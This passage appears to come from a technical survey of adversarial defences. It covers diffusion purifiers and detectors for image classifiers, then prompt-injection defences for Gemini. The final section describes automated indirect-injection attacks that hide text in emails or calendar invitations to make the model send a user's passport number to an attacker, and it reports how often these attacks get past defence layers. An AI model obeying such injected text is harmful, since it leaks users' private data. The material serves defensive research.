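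More elaborate attacks have not clearly outperformed simpler ones that use correct gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss at each denoising step. When Kassis and colleagues reran that attack with corrected gradients, majority-vote accuracy was again 39.45%.

DiffPure has also lost its early advantage on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 44.39% for DiffPure with a wide 50-layer network and 39.25% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Kassis and colleagues lowered DiffPure's score to 29.69% with a majority vote over eight copies.

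They then designed an attack that defeats even a large vote. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, which produces fine-grained patterns that noise easily hides. Their attack passes the image through smoothing filters whose weights differ from pixel to pixel, and adjusts those weights to cause a mistake. These changes spread smoothly over neighbouring pixels and survive the noise. DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a vote over 128 copies, and 0% on ImageNet with a vote over eight. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two other diffusion purifiers under this attack, but substantially better robustness for its own purifier, which optimises the image.

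This attack caps LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, rather than applying the 8/255 limit, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't prepare a classifier for such changes. In one test by Nie and colleagues, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept only 4.8% accuracy under StAdv, which slightly warps the image, while DiffPure kept 55.0%. Resistance to unfamiliar attacks is a good reason to want a purifier, but that test also relied on adjoint gradients.

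### In front of an adversarially trained classifier

Nie and colleagues call DiffPure "orthogonal" to adversarial training and recommend putting it in front of existing robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network scored 68.56% alone, DiffPure with an ordinary network scored about 71.3%, and the combination scored higher than either. But they again used AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, which had overstated DiffPure's own robustness by more than 20 points.

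Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with PGD and direct gradients. They used a purifier with only five denoising steps, so the attack could differentiate through all of it. The last row is a larger robust network that trained on generated images:

| Classifier | No purifier | Purifier, t = 0.1 | Purifier, t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0% | 44.77% | 50.43% |
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
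| Larger robust network | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The purifier lowered the accuracy of both robust classifiers, by 16 points for the better one at t = 0.2. At that noise level, the three stacks score within 2.6 points of each other, although the classifiers alone range from 0% to 69%. With this much noise, the purifier largely determines how robust the system is, and most of the benefit of adversarial training is lost.

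Wang and colleagues tested three purifiers in front of two robust classifiers: TRADES and AWP, a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights. The third purifier, LM, adjusts the image until the diffusion model considers it more likely. They ran four attacks on each combination. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the four reached, first as an average over ten tries and then counting only images that were right on all ten:

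| Purifier | Ordinary classifier | AWP (60.0% alone) | TRADES (53.1% alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.54% / 22.66% | 51.75% / 35.15% | 49.27% / 31.82% |
| GDMP | 41.64% / 27.54% | 58.26% / 45.68% | 51.57% / 41.38% |
| LM | 16.15% / 8.01% | 56.48% / 40.43% | 53.10% / 39.26% |

None of the six combinations beats its classifier alone, and LM with TRADES only matches it. Wang and colleagues mention a few cases of improvement, but none remains when each combination is scored on the strongest attack against it. For example, AWP with LM had 69.37% accuracy under PGD but 56.48% under the selective attack.

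Resubmitting an image helps an attacker much more when the defence includes the purifier. A robust classifier without random layers gives the same answer every time, so AWP's accuracy stays at 60.0% however often the attacker tries. With DiffPure in front, accuracy falls to 35.15% after ten tries.

Older purifiers offer little evidence to the contrary. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (Singh and Subramanyam, 2023) collects earlier results in which PixelDefend, under an oblivious attack, scored 61% with an ordinary classifier and 70% with an adversarially trained one, while Mądry's method alone scored 70.2%. It also lists results under BPDA attacks for ME-Net, which rebuilds an image from part of its pixels. ME-Net scored 40.8% with ordinary training and up to 55.1% with adversarial training, but the second figure comes from a larger network.

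### Why the protections do not add up

One problem is that the robust classifier has never trained on purified images, in which the diffusion model has redrawn the fine detail. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) attributes the accuracy that classifiers lose on such images to differences in data augmentation and training objectives between the diffusion model and the classifier.

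The denoiser is also a neural network with its own weaknesses. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack through the whole system mainly exploits the denoiser, pushing its output towards the wrong class. If the attacker can make the denoiser turn a photograph of a cat into something more dog-like, the classifier's resistance to changes of 8/255 helps little.

Lower clean accuracy is another problem, because every image misclassified without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. The larger robust network in Lee and Kim's test classifies 88.75% of clean images correctly. DiffPure lowers an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy by about six points, and a similar drop here would limit the combination to at most 83% accuracy under attack.

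The shortened purifier may have made this worse. In *ADBM*, reducing DiffPure from 100 denoising steps to five lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 68.75%. Lee and Kim's purifier may not have done the same damage, because purifiers with the same number of steps can differ, but the full version might have reduced their robust classifiers' accuracy less. The smaller losses found by Wang and colleagues fit that explanation.

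### Training the two parts for each other

If the mismatch is the problem, training the classifier on purified images should help. Singh and Subramanyam fine-tuned an ordinary classifier for 15 epochs on purified clean images. Their purifier generates a caption for the image and uses it to guide the diffusion model, since a caption often identifies the object correctly even when the classifier has been fooled. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.68% under an oblivious PGD attack, 62.63% under BPDA and 44.96% when BPDA also averaged over random draws. BPDA treated the purifier as the identity, so even the lowest figure may overstate the defence's robustness.

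Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, trained the purifier instead. They mixed an adversarial perturbation into the Gaussian noise during training, so that the denoiser learned to remove both, and compressed the denoising into a single step. They reported 74.19% robust accuracy on ImageNet. However, their training attacks targeted the classifier without running the purifier. Zhou and colleagues blamed this practice for denoisers weakening robust classifiers.

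*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* favours a non-diffusion purifier trained directly on a purification loss. This purifier preserved more of the classifier's accuracy, but only in tests with oblivious attacks. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes training the purifier and classifier together, and notes that the purifier would then lose its ability to work with any classifier. That ability is one of the main practical attractions of an input layer.

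### The cost of running and testing a purifier

In tests by Nie and colleagues on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image at t = 0.1 took 10.56 seconds, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at t = 0.15. A majority vote over ten copies takes ten times as much computation.

Attacking the system takes far more computation. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, the attacker computes 4,000 gradients per image, each through the whole chain of denoising steps. Lee and Kim estimate that one such experiment takes almost ten days on an A100, a faster processor, even with only 30 denoising steps.

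Most of these tests therefore use 512 or 256 images instead of CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000. A score near 50% then has a margin of error of about four points with 512 images and six with 256. A loss of one or two points, like that of TRADES at t = 0.1, could be due to chance.

Using less compute for an attack can make the robustness estimate much less accurate. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using a shortened approximation of its purifier, and varied how coarse the approximation was. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 46.84% when the approximation's steps were five times as long as the real ones, and 62.93% when they were 25 times as long. An evaluator with only enough compute for the coarser version would have overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 16 points.

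The one-step purifier by Lei and colleagues takes about 0.1 seconds per image. Purifiers this fast would be easier to deploy and much easier to test thoroughly.

### Guarantees from denoising

Denoising can also provide a mathematical guarantee, without any adversarial training. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the most common label. A diffusion model can denoise the copies first, so that an ordinary classifier can read them. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

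$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. The L2 length is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. An attacker who changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, well outside that radius. Kassis and colleagues also point out that each guarantee requires thousands of noisy copies of the image, which takes too much computation for most uses.

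## Detectors that reject inputs

A detector doesn't change the images it accepts, so a robust classifier behind it never receives redrawn images like those a purifier produces. Detection is not much easier than purification once attackers know about the detector, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

### Two conditions in one loss

Let D(x) be the detector's score, with positive values meaning rejection. The attacker now has to fool the classifier and pass the detector with the same perturbation:

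$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x+\delta)\ne y,\qquad D(x+\delta)\le 0$$

A combined loss handles both conditions:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

The weight λ sets how much passing the detector matters, and the attacker can try several values of λ. Suppose an image has two pixel values, the gradient of the classifier's loss is (4, 1) and the gradient of the detector's score is (1, 3). An attack on the classifier alone raises both pixel values by 2, which raises the loss by 10 and the detector's score by 8. With λ = 1 the combined gradient is (3, −2), so the attacker raises the first value by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The loss still rises by 6, but the detector's score falls by 4. *USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector in this way, subtracting the detection statistic from the classifier's loss.

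The attacker can also treat "rejected" as one more class. If F(x) lists the classifier's raw scores for N classes, Carlini and Wagner's construction defines a new classifier G:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (D(x)+1)\,\max_j F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

As long as the largest raw score is positive, class N+1 scores highest exactly when the detector rejects the input. With scores of 6 for cat and 4 for dog and D = 0.5, "rejected" scores highest, at 9. If the attacker raises dog to 7 and lowers D to −0.2, "rejected" scores only 5.6, and the system outputs "dog". Any standard attack on G that aims for a wrong label other than N+1 therefore meets both conditions. With several detectors, D is the highest of their scores.

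### Three combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each, using up to 100 test images per dataset. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would succeed, so a stronger defence should require a larger one. They measured the perturbation's size as its L2 length, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

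Feature squeezing compares a model's predictions for an image and its squeezed copies, and was designed to combine different squeezing methods. Reducing the colour depth removes small changes to many pixels, and a median filter removes large changes to a few. To attack this combination, Warren He and colleagues computed gradients through the original image and the smoothed copy together. They left the colour-reduced copy out of this calculation because rounding has no usable gradient, but included it when checking whether an image passed the detector.

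The "specialists plus one" defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines a general classifier with two specialists per class. For each class, one specialist covers the classes that attacks most often confuse it with, and the other covers the rest. If the general classifier and all relevant specialists agree, the prediction gets high confidence. Otherwise the system takes a majority vote, and the low confidence marks the image as suspicious. To attack this defence, He et al. picked a wrong label at random and added up the losses of every classifier able to output it, so that all of them would agree on that label.

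The third combination joined three detectors not designed to work together. Gong's detector is a second classifier that separates clean images from attacked ones. Metzen's does the same using the first classifier's inner layers, and Feinman's checks whether activations in the last hidden layer are typical of clean images. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The attack by He and colleagues targeted all three detectors at once through G.

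All three attacks succeeded on every image. These are the average distortions they needed:

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Separate parts | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 (colour), 1.57 (smoothing) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 (colour), 0.205 (smoothing) | 0.601 |
| Specialists plus one | MNIST | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
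| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not listed | 0.18 |

On MNIST, an attack needed 23% more distortion to fool the two squeezers combined than to fool colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 the combination appeared weaker than colour reduction alone, but it can't really be weaker, because an image that passes the combined detector gets nearly the same prediction after colour reduction and so should usually fool that defence too. The distortion of 0.945 reported for colour reduction alone is probably too high because the attack, which had no gradient for the rounding, missed smaller perturbations.

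Attacked CIFAR-10 images also looked less suspicious than clean ones. Their average disagreement score was 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals.

He and colleagues call all these distortions small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, but more debatable for MNIST, where a length of 4.76 equals changing all 784 pixels by 17% of the brightness range.

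To explain why combining the three detectors helped so little, He et al. built attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the others. Images made to evade Gong's detector also evaded Feinman's 96% of the time and Metzen's 43% of the time. Images made to evade Feinman's detector evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time. None of the three combinations included an adversarially trained classifier, so these results apply only to detectors used without adversarial training.

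### A failed filter reused as a detector

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) return to the idea behind feature squeezing in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*. They tested six simple filters, including blurring and JPEG compression, on three networks. They used the one-step fast gradient sign method, targeting the network but not the filter. With its best filter, ResNet50 recovered the correct label for 52% of attacked images. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two small networks designed for phones and cameras, recovered 26% and 0.6% with theirs.

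Mukta and colleagues propose using the failed filters as detectors, which would reject an input if filtering it changes the network's output too much. They did not test this detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could keep the change small, as He and colleagues had done against feature squeezing nine years earlier.

Their own data are also evidence against the rule. On EfficientNetB0, reducing images to 4 bits changed the label of 43% of clean images. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms would have to ignore almost nine in ten of those changes, and it would then ignore similar changes in attacked images. Mukta and colleagues say that attacked outputs stay "largely unchanged". If so, a rule that rejects large changes would mostly reject clean images. Their claim is uncertain, however, because they counted only how often the correct label came back, and a filter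 may have turned one wrong label into another.

### Athena's reply

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA* (earlier titled *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*) that He's combinations had too few parts and too little variety. Athena combines the outputs of many weak defences by voting or averaging, and does not reject inputs. Each weak defence applies one transformation, such as a rotation or a denoising filter, and has its own classifier trained on images transformed that way. Meng and colleagues built 72 weak defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100.

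They tested it against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- **No knowledge of the defence.** The attacks targeted an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, Athena made fewer errors than an adversarially trained network in most tests, although it fell 2 to 4 points behind the best alternative under the largest perturbations of four attacks.
- **Queries only.** A version with 12 weak defences reduced the success of attacks transferred from a copied model by about a quarter on average. It also forced a label-only attack to use larger perturbations.
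- **Full knowledge.** The attacker added up one-step perturbations, each aimed at a single weak defence, until most of the 22 were wrong or the distortion reached a limit. At the tightest limit this fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of images, and at the loosest on 71.8%.

The full-knowledge attack was weak by the standards of 2020. It used the fast gradient sign method, the simplest gradient attack, on one part at a time, so it did not search for a single perturbation that fools all of them. Meng and colleagues also ran an attack that averaged gradients over the weak defences with EoT, and it succeeded more often as the attacker knew more of them. For simplicity, they sampled only rotations, shifts and noise.

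Athena stresses that the strongest attacks took 34 seconds per image and distorted the images heavily. A determined attacker could easily spend that long, and a better optimiser might need much less distortion. On MNIST, a detector caught 89.8% of the most strongly attacked images, but the attack wasn't designed to evade it. Athena therefore shows that variety helps against attackers who don't know the defence, but it doesn't refute He's conclusion about adaptive attackers.

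### A test of whether a detector claim is plausible

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a way to judge a detector without attacking it. A system with a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system could build an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that is robust at distance ε/2.

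The classifier receives an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the label. If not, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. At least one exists, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is also close to the original:

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

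The system is robust within ε, so if it accepts x′, its label for x′ must be correct. The search could take an impractical amount of computation, but it needs no new training data.

A CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 shows how to use the theorem. The classifier got 5% of clean images wrong, and the detector rejected 20% of clean images and missed 19% of its designers' attacks with an L2 budget of 4. Even if these failures never overlap, the system is robust on at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% of images. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2 can be built, but the best classifier that Tramèr knew of had only 10% robust accuracy at that budget. It is much more likely that the designers' attack was too weak than that they had made a huge advance in robust classification without noticing.

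Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. For example, feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied a classifier with 67% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best existing classifier. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against attacks that ignored the detector.

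The theorem cannot disprove a claim, because unlimited computation might make classifiers more robust. Tramèr doubts this because nobody knows how to use extra computation this way and a shortage of data seems to be the tighter limit. The comparison also has to use current classifiers, which have improved since 2021.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε if the system rejects every input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. With known methods, a reject option should therefore help about as much as halving the attacker's budget. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees are close to this prediction. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

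### Scoring a system that may abstain

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and its detector wrongly rejects 45 of those. Of the other 855, an attacker can get a wrong label past the detector on 400. On 300 more, the attacker can only force a rejection, and the last 155 stay correct whatever the attacker does. Robust accuracy is 45.5% if rejecting an attacked image counts as correct, and 15.5% if it counts as an error. Both scores count the 45 false alarms as errors, whereas a detection rate alone would not include them.

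False alarms matter even more in everyday use, where attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that rejects 5% of clean inputs raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it could catch.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that leaving rejections unpenalised rewards systems that reject too readily. An adversarially trained MNIST model called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and scored 75.5% under that rule. But for 99.3% of images, it rejected at least one version with a perturbation a twentieth the size of the largest the attacker was allowed. If a car's camera rejects a barely altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in.

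They propose a score between the two extremes. Writing ⊥ for a rejection, the error at a chosen α between 0 and 1 is

$$R(\alpha)=\Pr\big[\,f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\text{ for some }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ \text{ or }\ f(x+\delta)=\bot\text{ for some }\|\delta\|\le\alpha\varepsilon\,\big]$$

At α = 0, only rejections of clean images count as errors, and at α = 1 all rejections do. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve so that users can calculate the loss using their own penalties for rejection.

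*ATRO* (2020) instead gives every rejection a fixed penalty c, where a wrong label has a penalty of 1. With two classes, c must be between 0 and ½. If c is 0, the system can reject everything without penalty, and if c is ½ or more, it does at least as well by guessing as by rejecting. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness remains no matter how the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

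### Rejection with adversarially trained classifiers

Tramèr's result does not rule out that a reject option could help a robust classifier. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) was an early proposal to make an adversarially trained classifier abstain on every input within a set distance of its decision boundary. Training the classifier and the abstention region together gave better results. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, trained an extra module to correct the classifier's confidence and found that it worked with several forms of adversarial training.

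Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of rejecting inputs near the decision boundary. Their method, CPR, takes an already trained robust classifier and runs ten PGD steps from each input, changing no pixel value by more than about 1.4/255. If the label changes, the system rejects the input. An attacker therefore needs an image that gets the same wrong label before and after these steps, and they used BPDA to search for one. With a TRADES-trained classifier, robust accuracy was 61.5% under AutoAttack, which ignores the check, and 57.2% under the strongest adaptive attack.

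The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under all their attacks combined, except in the last column, which comes from a smaller set. Both rejection rules reject about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right.

| Classifier | Reject on low confidence, rejecting attacks is free | CPR, rejecting attacks is free | CPR, every rejection is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 50.0% | 56.7% | at most 44.4% |
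| TRADES | 50.0% | 57.1% | at most 45.9% |

CPR gains about 7 points over the simpler rule. This barely changes if rejections of perturbations up to a tenth of the budget count as errors, so the gain doesn't come from rejecting almost clean images. CPR's score is also plausible by Tramèr's test, since 57% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57% at 4/255, which is below the 79% of the best classifier in that comparison. With 1,000 test images, each score has a margin of error of about three points.

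Whether CPR improves on the classifier alone depends on how heavily rejections are penalised. CPR never corrects a label, so it can only lower the score if every rejection counts as an error. It suits a system that can hand rejected images to a person, but not one that must always answer. It also adds ten forward and backward passes per image.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, adversarially train the detector instead of the classifier. They keep an ordinary classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier.

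The classifier was right on 93.0% of clean images and the verifier rejected 5.5% of them, so about 88% got a correct answer. If rejected attacks don't count as errors, robust accuracy is about 40% at best. Mądry's 2017 network, with no detector, had 87.3% clean accuracy and about 44% robust accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it suggests that moving adversarial training into a detector doesn't avoid the usual loss of clean accuracy.

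The verifier also did badly against a type of perturbation it had not been trained on. It accepted 96% of successful attacks with an L2 budget of 3.0, well above the 1.74 that the 8/255 limit allows.

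## Language models trained against attacks and placed behind filters

Developers of language models often train the model on attacks and then add prompts, rewriting steps and guard models around it. In their published tests, these outer layers have usually made the trained model harder to attack, which is a better record than input defences have with robust image classifiers. But the attackers in these tests work by trial and error with a limited number of tries, and it is often unclear whether they tuned their attacks to the complete system.

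### What changes when the input is text

Without a limit ε on how far the attacker can change an input, the trainer has no small region to search around each example, so no training run can cover everything the attacker might send.

Removing an attack by rewriting text is also harder than removing one by purifying an image. The perturbation in a photograph is noise added to the picture, but an injected instruction is ordinary, meaningful text, so a faithful paraphrase preserves it.

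Text is discrete, so a word can't be nudged towards another word the way a pixel value can be raised by 2, and a gradient doesn't translate directly into a better prompt. Many attacks instead work by trying a prompt, observing how the system responds, and revising the prompt. Evaluators must also decide what counts as success, because an answer to a jailbreak can be more or less harmful, while a classifier's label is either right or wrong. The grader is often another language model.

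Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, chose a setting in which success is easy to check. A user asks Google's Gemini model to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. The conversation contains a secret, such as a passport number, and the email or invitation contains the attacker's text a. The attack succeeds only if Gemini issues a working command that sends the correct secret to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the secret s or the rest of the conversation u, and so looks for one text that works on average:

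$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{u,s}\big[A\big(M(u,s,a),\,s\big)\big]$$

M is the model's output. A is 1 if the output contains the working command with the secret in it, and 0 otherwise. The average serves the same purpose as in EoT, but it is taken over conversations the attacker can't see rather than over random transformations. If a layer p rewrites incoming text, p(a) replaces a in the formula. If a guard model screens the exchange, the attack must also get past the guard, just as an image attack must get past a detector.

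Because A is all or nothing, a near miss scores no better than a flat refusal, which gives the attacker's search little guidance. Shi and colleagues tried using the model's output probabilities as a finer signal, but these predicted success poorly. An attack on a language model can therefore fail because the search had too little guidance, much as PGD stalls when a defence masks its gradients.

### Eight layers around Gemini 2.0

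Shi and colleagues ran three automated attacks. In Actor-Critic and TAP, a language model writes and revises the hostile text in ordinary prose, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens. They tuned each attack's text on invented conversations, then measured how often its best text succeeded on conversations not used for tuning. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, in every scenario at least one attack succeeded on more than 70% of 500 test conversations, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

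They then tested eight published or home-made defences on one scenario, the theft of a passport number through a calendar invitation. Without a defence, the three attacks succeeded between 96.8% and 100% of the time. In the table, the oblivious attacks tuned their text against the bare model and the adaptive ones tuned it with the defence in place. Each figure is the highest of the three attacks, so lower is better for the defender:

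| Layer | What it does | Oblivious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Describes injections and illustrates them before the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Puts marker tokens throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions there | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to expose private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
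| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Has the same model judge the retrieved text and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has a separate model judge the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has a separate model judge the user's request and the response only | 0.4% | 3.0% |

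Two of the layers look better under the adaptive attack than under the oblivious one. This can't reflect real security, because an attacker who knows about a layer can still send text tuned on the bare model. The fairest score for each layer is therefore the higher of its two figures. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the oblivious one in only 16 of the 24 pairings of attack and defence, and Shi and colleagues suspect that something like gradient masking is the cause. Language models need testing with both kinds of attack, for the same reason that Croce and colleagues ran transferred attacks alongside direct ones.

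By that standard, only the Warning and the user-instruction classifier gave strong protection. It probably helps that the classifier never reads the attacker's text, because the attacker can influence it only through Gemini's response. Strictly, this classifier and the other two that read responses are output checks, while the prompts, the paraphraser and the perplexity filter act on the input.

Both successful layers suit simple requests such as "summarise this invitation", where sending out a passport number is plainly out of place. Shi and colleagues warn that the Warning and the classifiers probably overfit to this kind of task and may do worse when an attack needs several steps. The Warning would also hinder a user who wants the model to send personal details to someone they trust.

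The position of a defensive prompt can matter more than its content. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Actor-Critic attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time when the system instructions included two worked examples. A single example of an attack handled correctly, placed after the retrieved email, cut this to 19.8%. The later position also lowered the quality score of ordinary summaries from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.20.

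Guard models can also flag harmless text. Shi and colleagues measured false alarms on 10,000 summaries of spam emails that contained no injected instructions. The retrieved-data classifier flagged 31.1% of them when it guarded Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% when it guarded Flash, probably because it came from a model fine-tuned to detect objectionable content, which spam resembles. Self-reflection flagged 2% with Pro and none with Flash.

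### Training Gemini on the attacks

For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues added adversarial fine-tuning. They invented a wide range of conversations and tools, ran the three attacks on them, and used the successful attack texts as examples from which another method generated thousands more. To get a safe response to each successful attack, they ran the model again with the Warning in place, then used the user-instruction classifier to discard any response that still followed the attacker. They trained the model on the remaining pairs of attacks and responses, and also used reinforcement learning against attacks.

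The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the lesson carries over. The attacks on each model were tuned to that model:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

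Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, the mean of the six drops in percentage points. The reduction is smaller for an attacker who can choose the best method, whose success rate falls from 99.8% to 53.6% with the email tool but only from 100% to 94.6% with the calendar tool. Training nearly eliminated successful random-token attacks, but attacks written in ordinary prose still succeeded much more often.

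An oblivious test suggested far more progress. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts tuned against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the fine-tuning data. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They note that stopping at this test would have led them to the wrong conclusion about Gemini 2.5.

Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. A model that is better at following instructions can be easier to attack, because it also follows the attacker's instructions better, and Shi and colleagues think this partly hid the benefit of the training.

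Adversarial training reportedly caused no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would be a clear difference from image classifiers. The main evidence given is the model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, which was level with other top models. A small loss could go unnoticed without a comparison to an otherwise identical model that skipped the adversarial training.

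### A warning in front of the trained model

Shi and colleagues then put the Warning in front of Gemini 2.5, a direct example of adding an input layer to a model already trained on attacks. These are the success rates of TAP in the calendar scenario:

| Model | No outer layer | With the Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination did better than either part alone, and Shi and colleagues present it as a demonstration of defence-in-depth, but almost all the protection comes from the Warning. Adding the Warning lowers the trained model's attack success rate by about 88 percentage points, while moving from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 with the Warning in place lowers the rate by fewer than 5. The trained model alone was barely more robust than an undefended one in this scenario, so the large gain from adding the Warning resembles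 the gains that weak image classifiers got from purifiers.

The 4.6-point difference is also uncertain because it is between two generations of Gemini, and each figure is the success rate of the single best text that a search happened to find. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they tuned TAP against Gemini 2.5 and the Warning together. This matters because TAP's success rate against the Warning on Gemini 2.0 was 1.2% when the attack was oblivious and 10.8% when it was adaptive.

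The two layers aren't independent either. The safe responses used in fine-tuning came from a model that had read the Warning, so the training was partly meant to make the model behave as if it always saw the Warning. This had not worked well with the calendar tool, because adding the actual Warning still made a huge difference. A model that had fully learned to do this might gain much less from reading the Warning.

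### Attacking activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training avoids the problem of searching through text by attacking the model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer of the network to the next. If h stands for the early layers and g for the rest, the trainer solves a version of Mądry's original problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

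Here x is a prompt and y is the desired response, such as a refusal. The perturbation δ now changes activations, so it can vary smoothly. Gradients can therefore be used again to find it, and the budget ε can again limit its size. But ε doesn't translate simply into a limit on wording. Some perturbations within the budget may match no text that anyone could write, and a cleverly worded prompt may move the activations further than ε. The method aims to protect against kinds of attack that the trainer hasn't seen. Shi and colleagues cite related work in which robustness to smooth changes in a model's inputs carried over to attacks made of real text.

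*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends combining adversarial training with other safeguards because training alone may never make a model fully robust to jailbreaks. It cites image research, where an attacker with white-box access to a classifier can still easily find adversarial examples after more than 9,000 papers.

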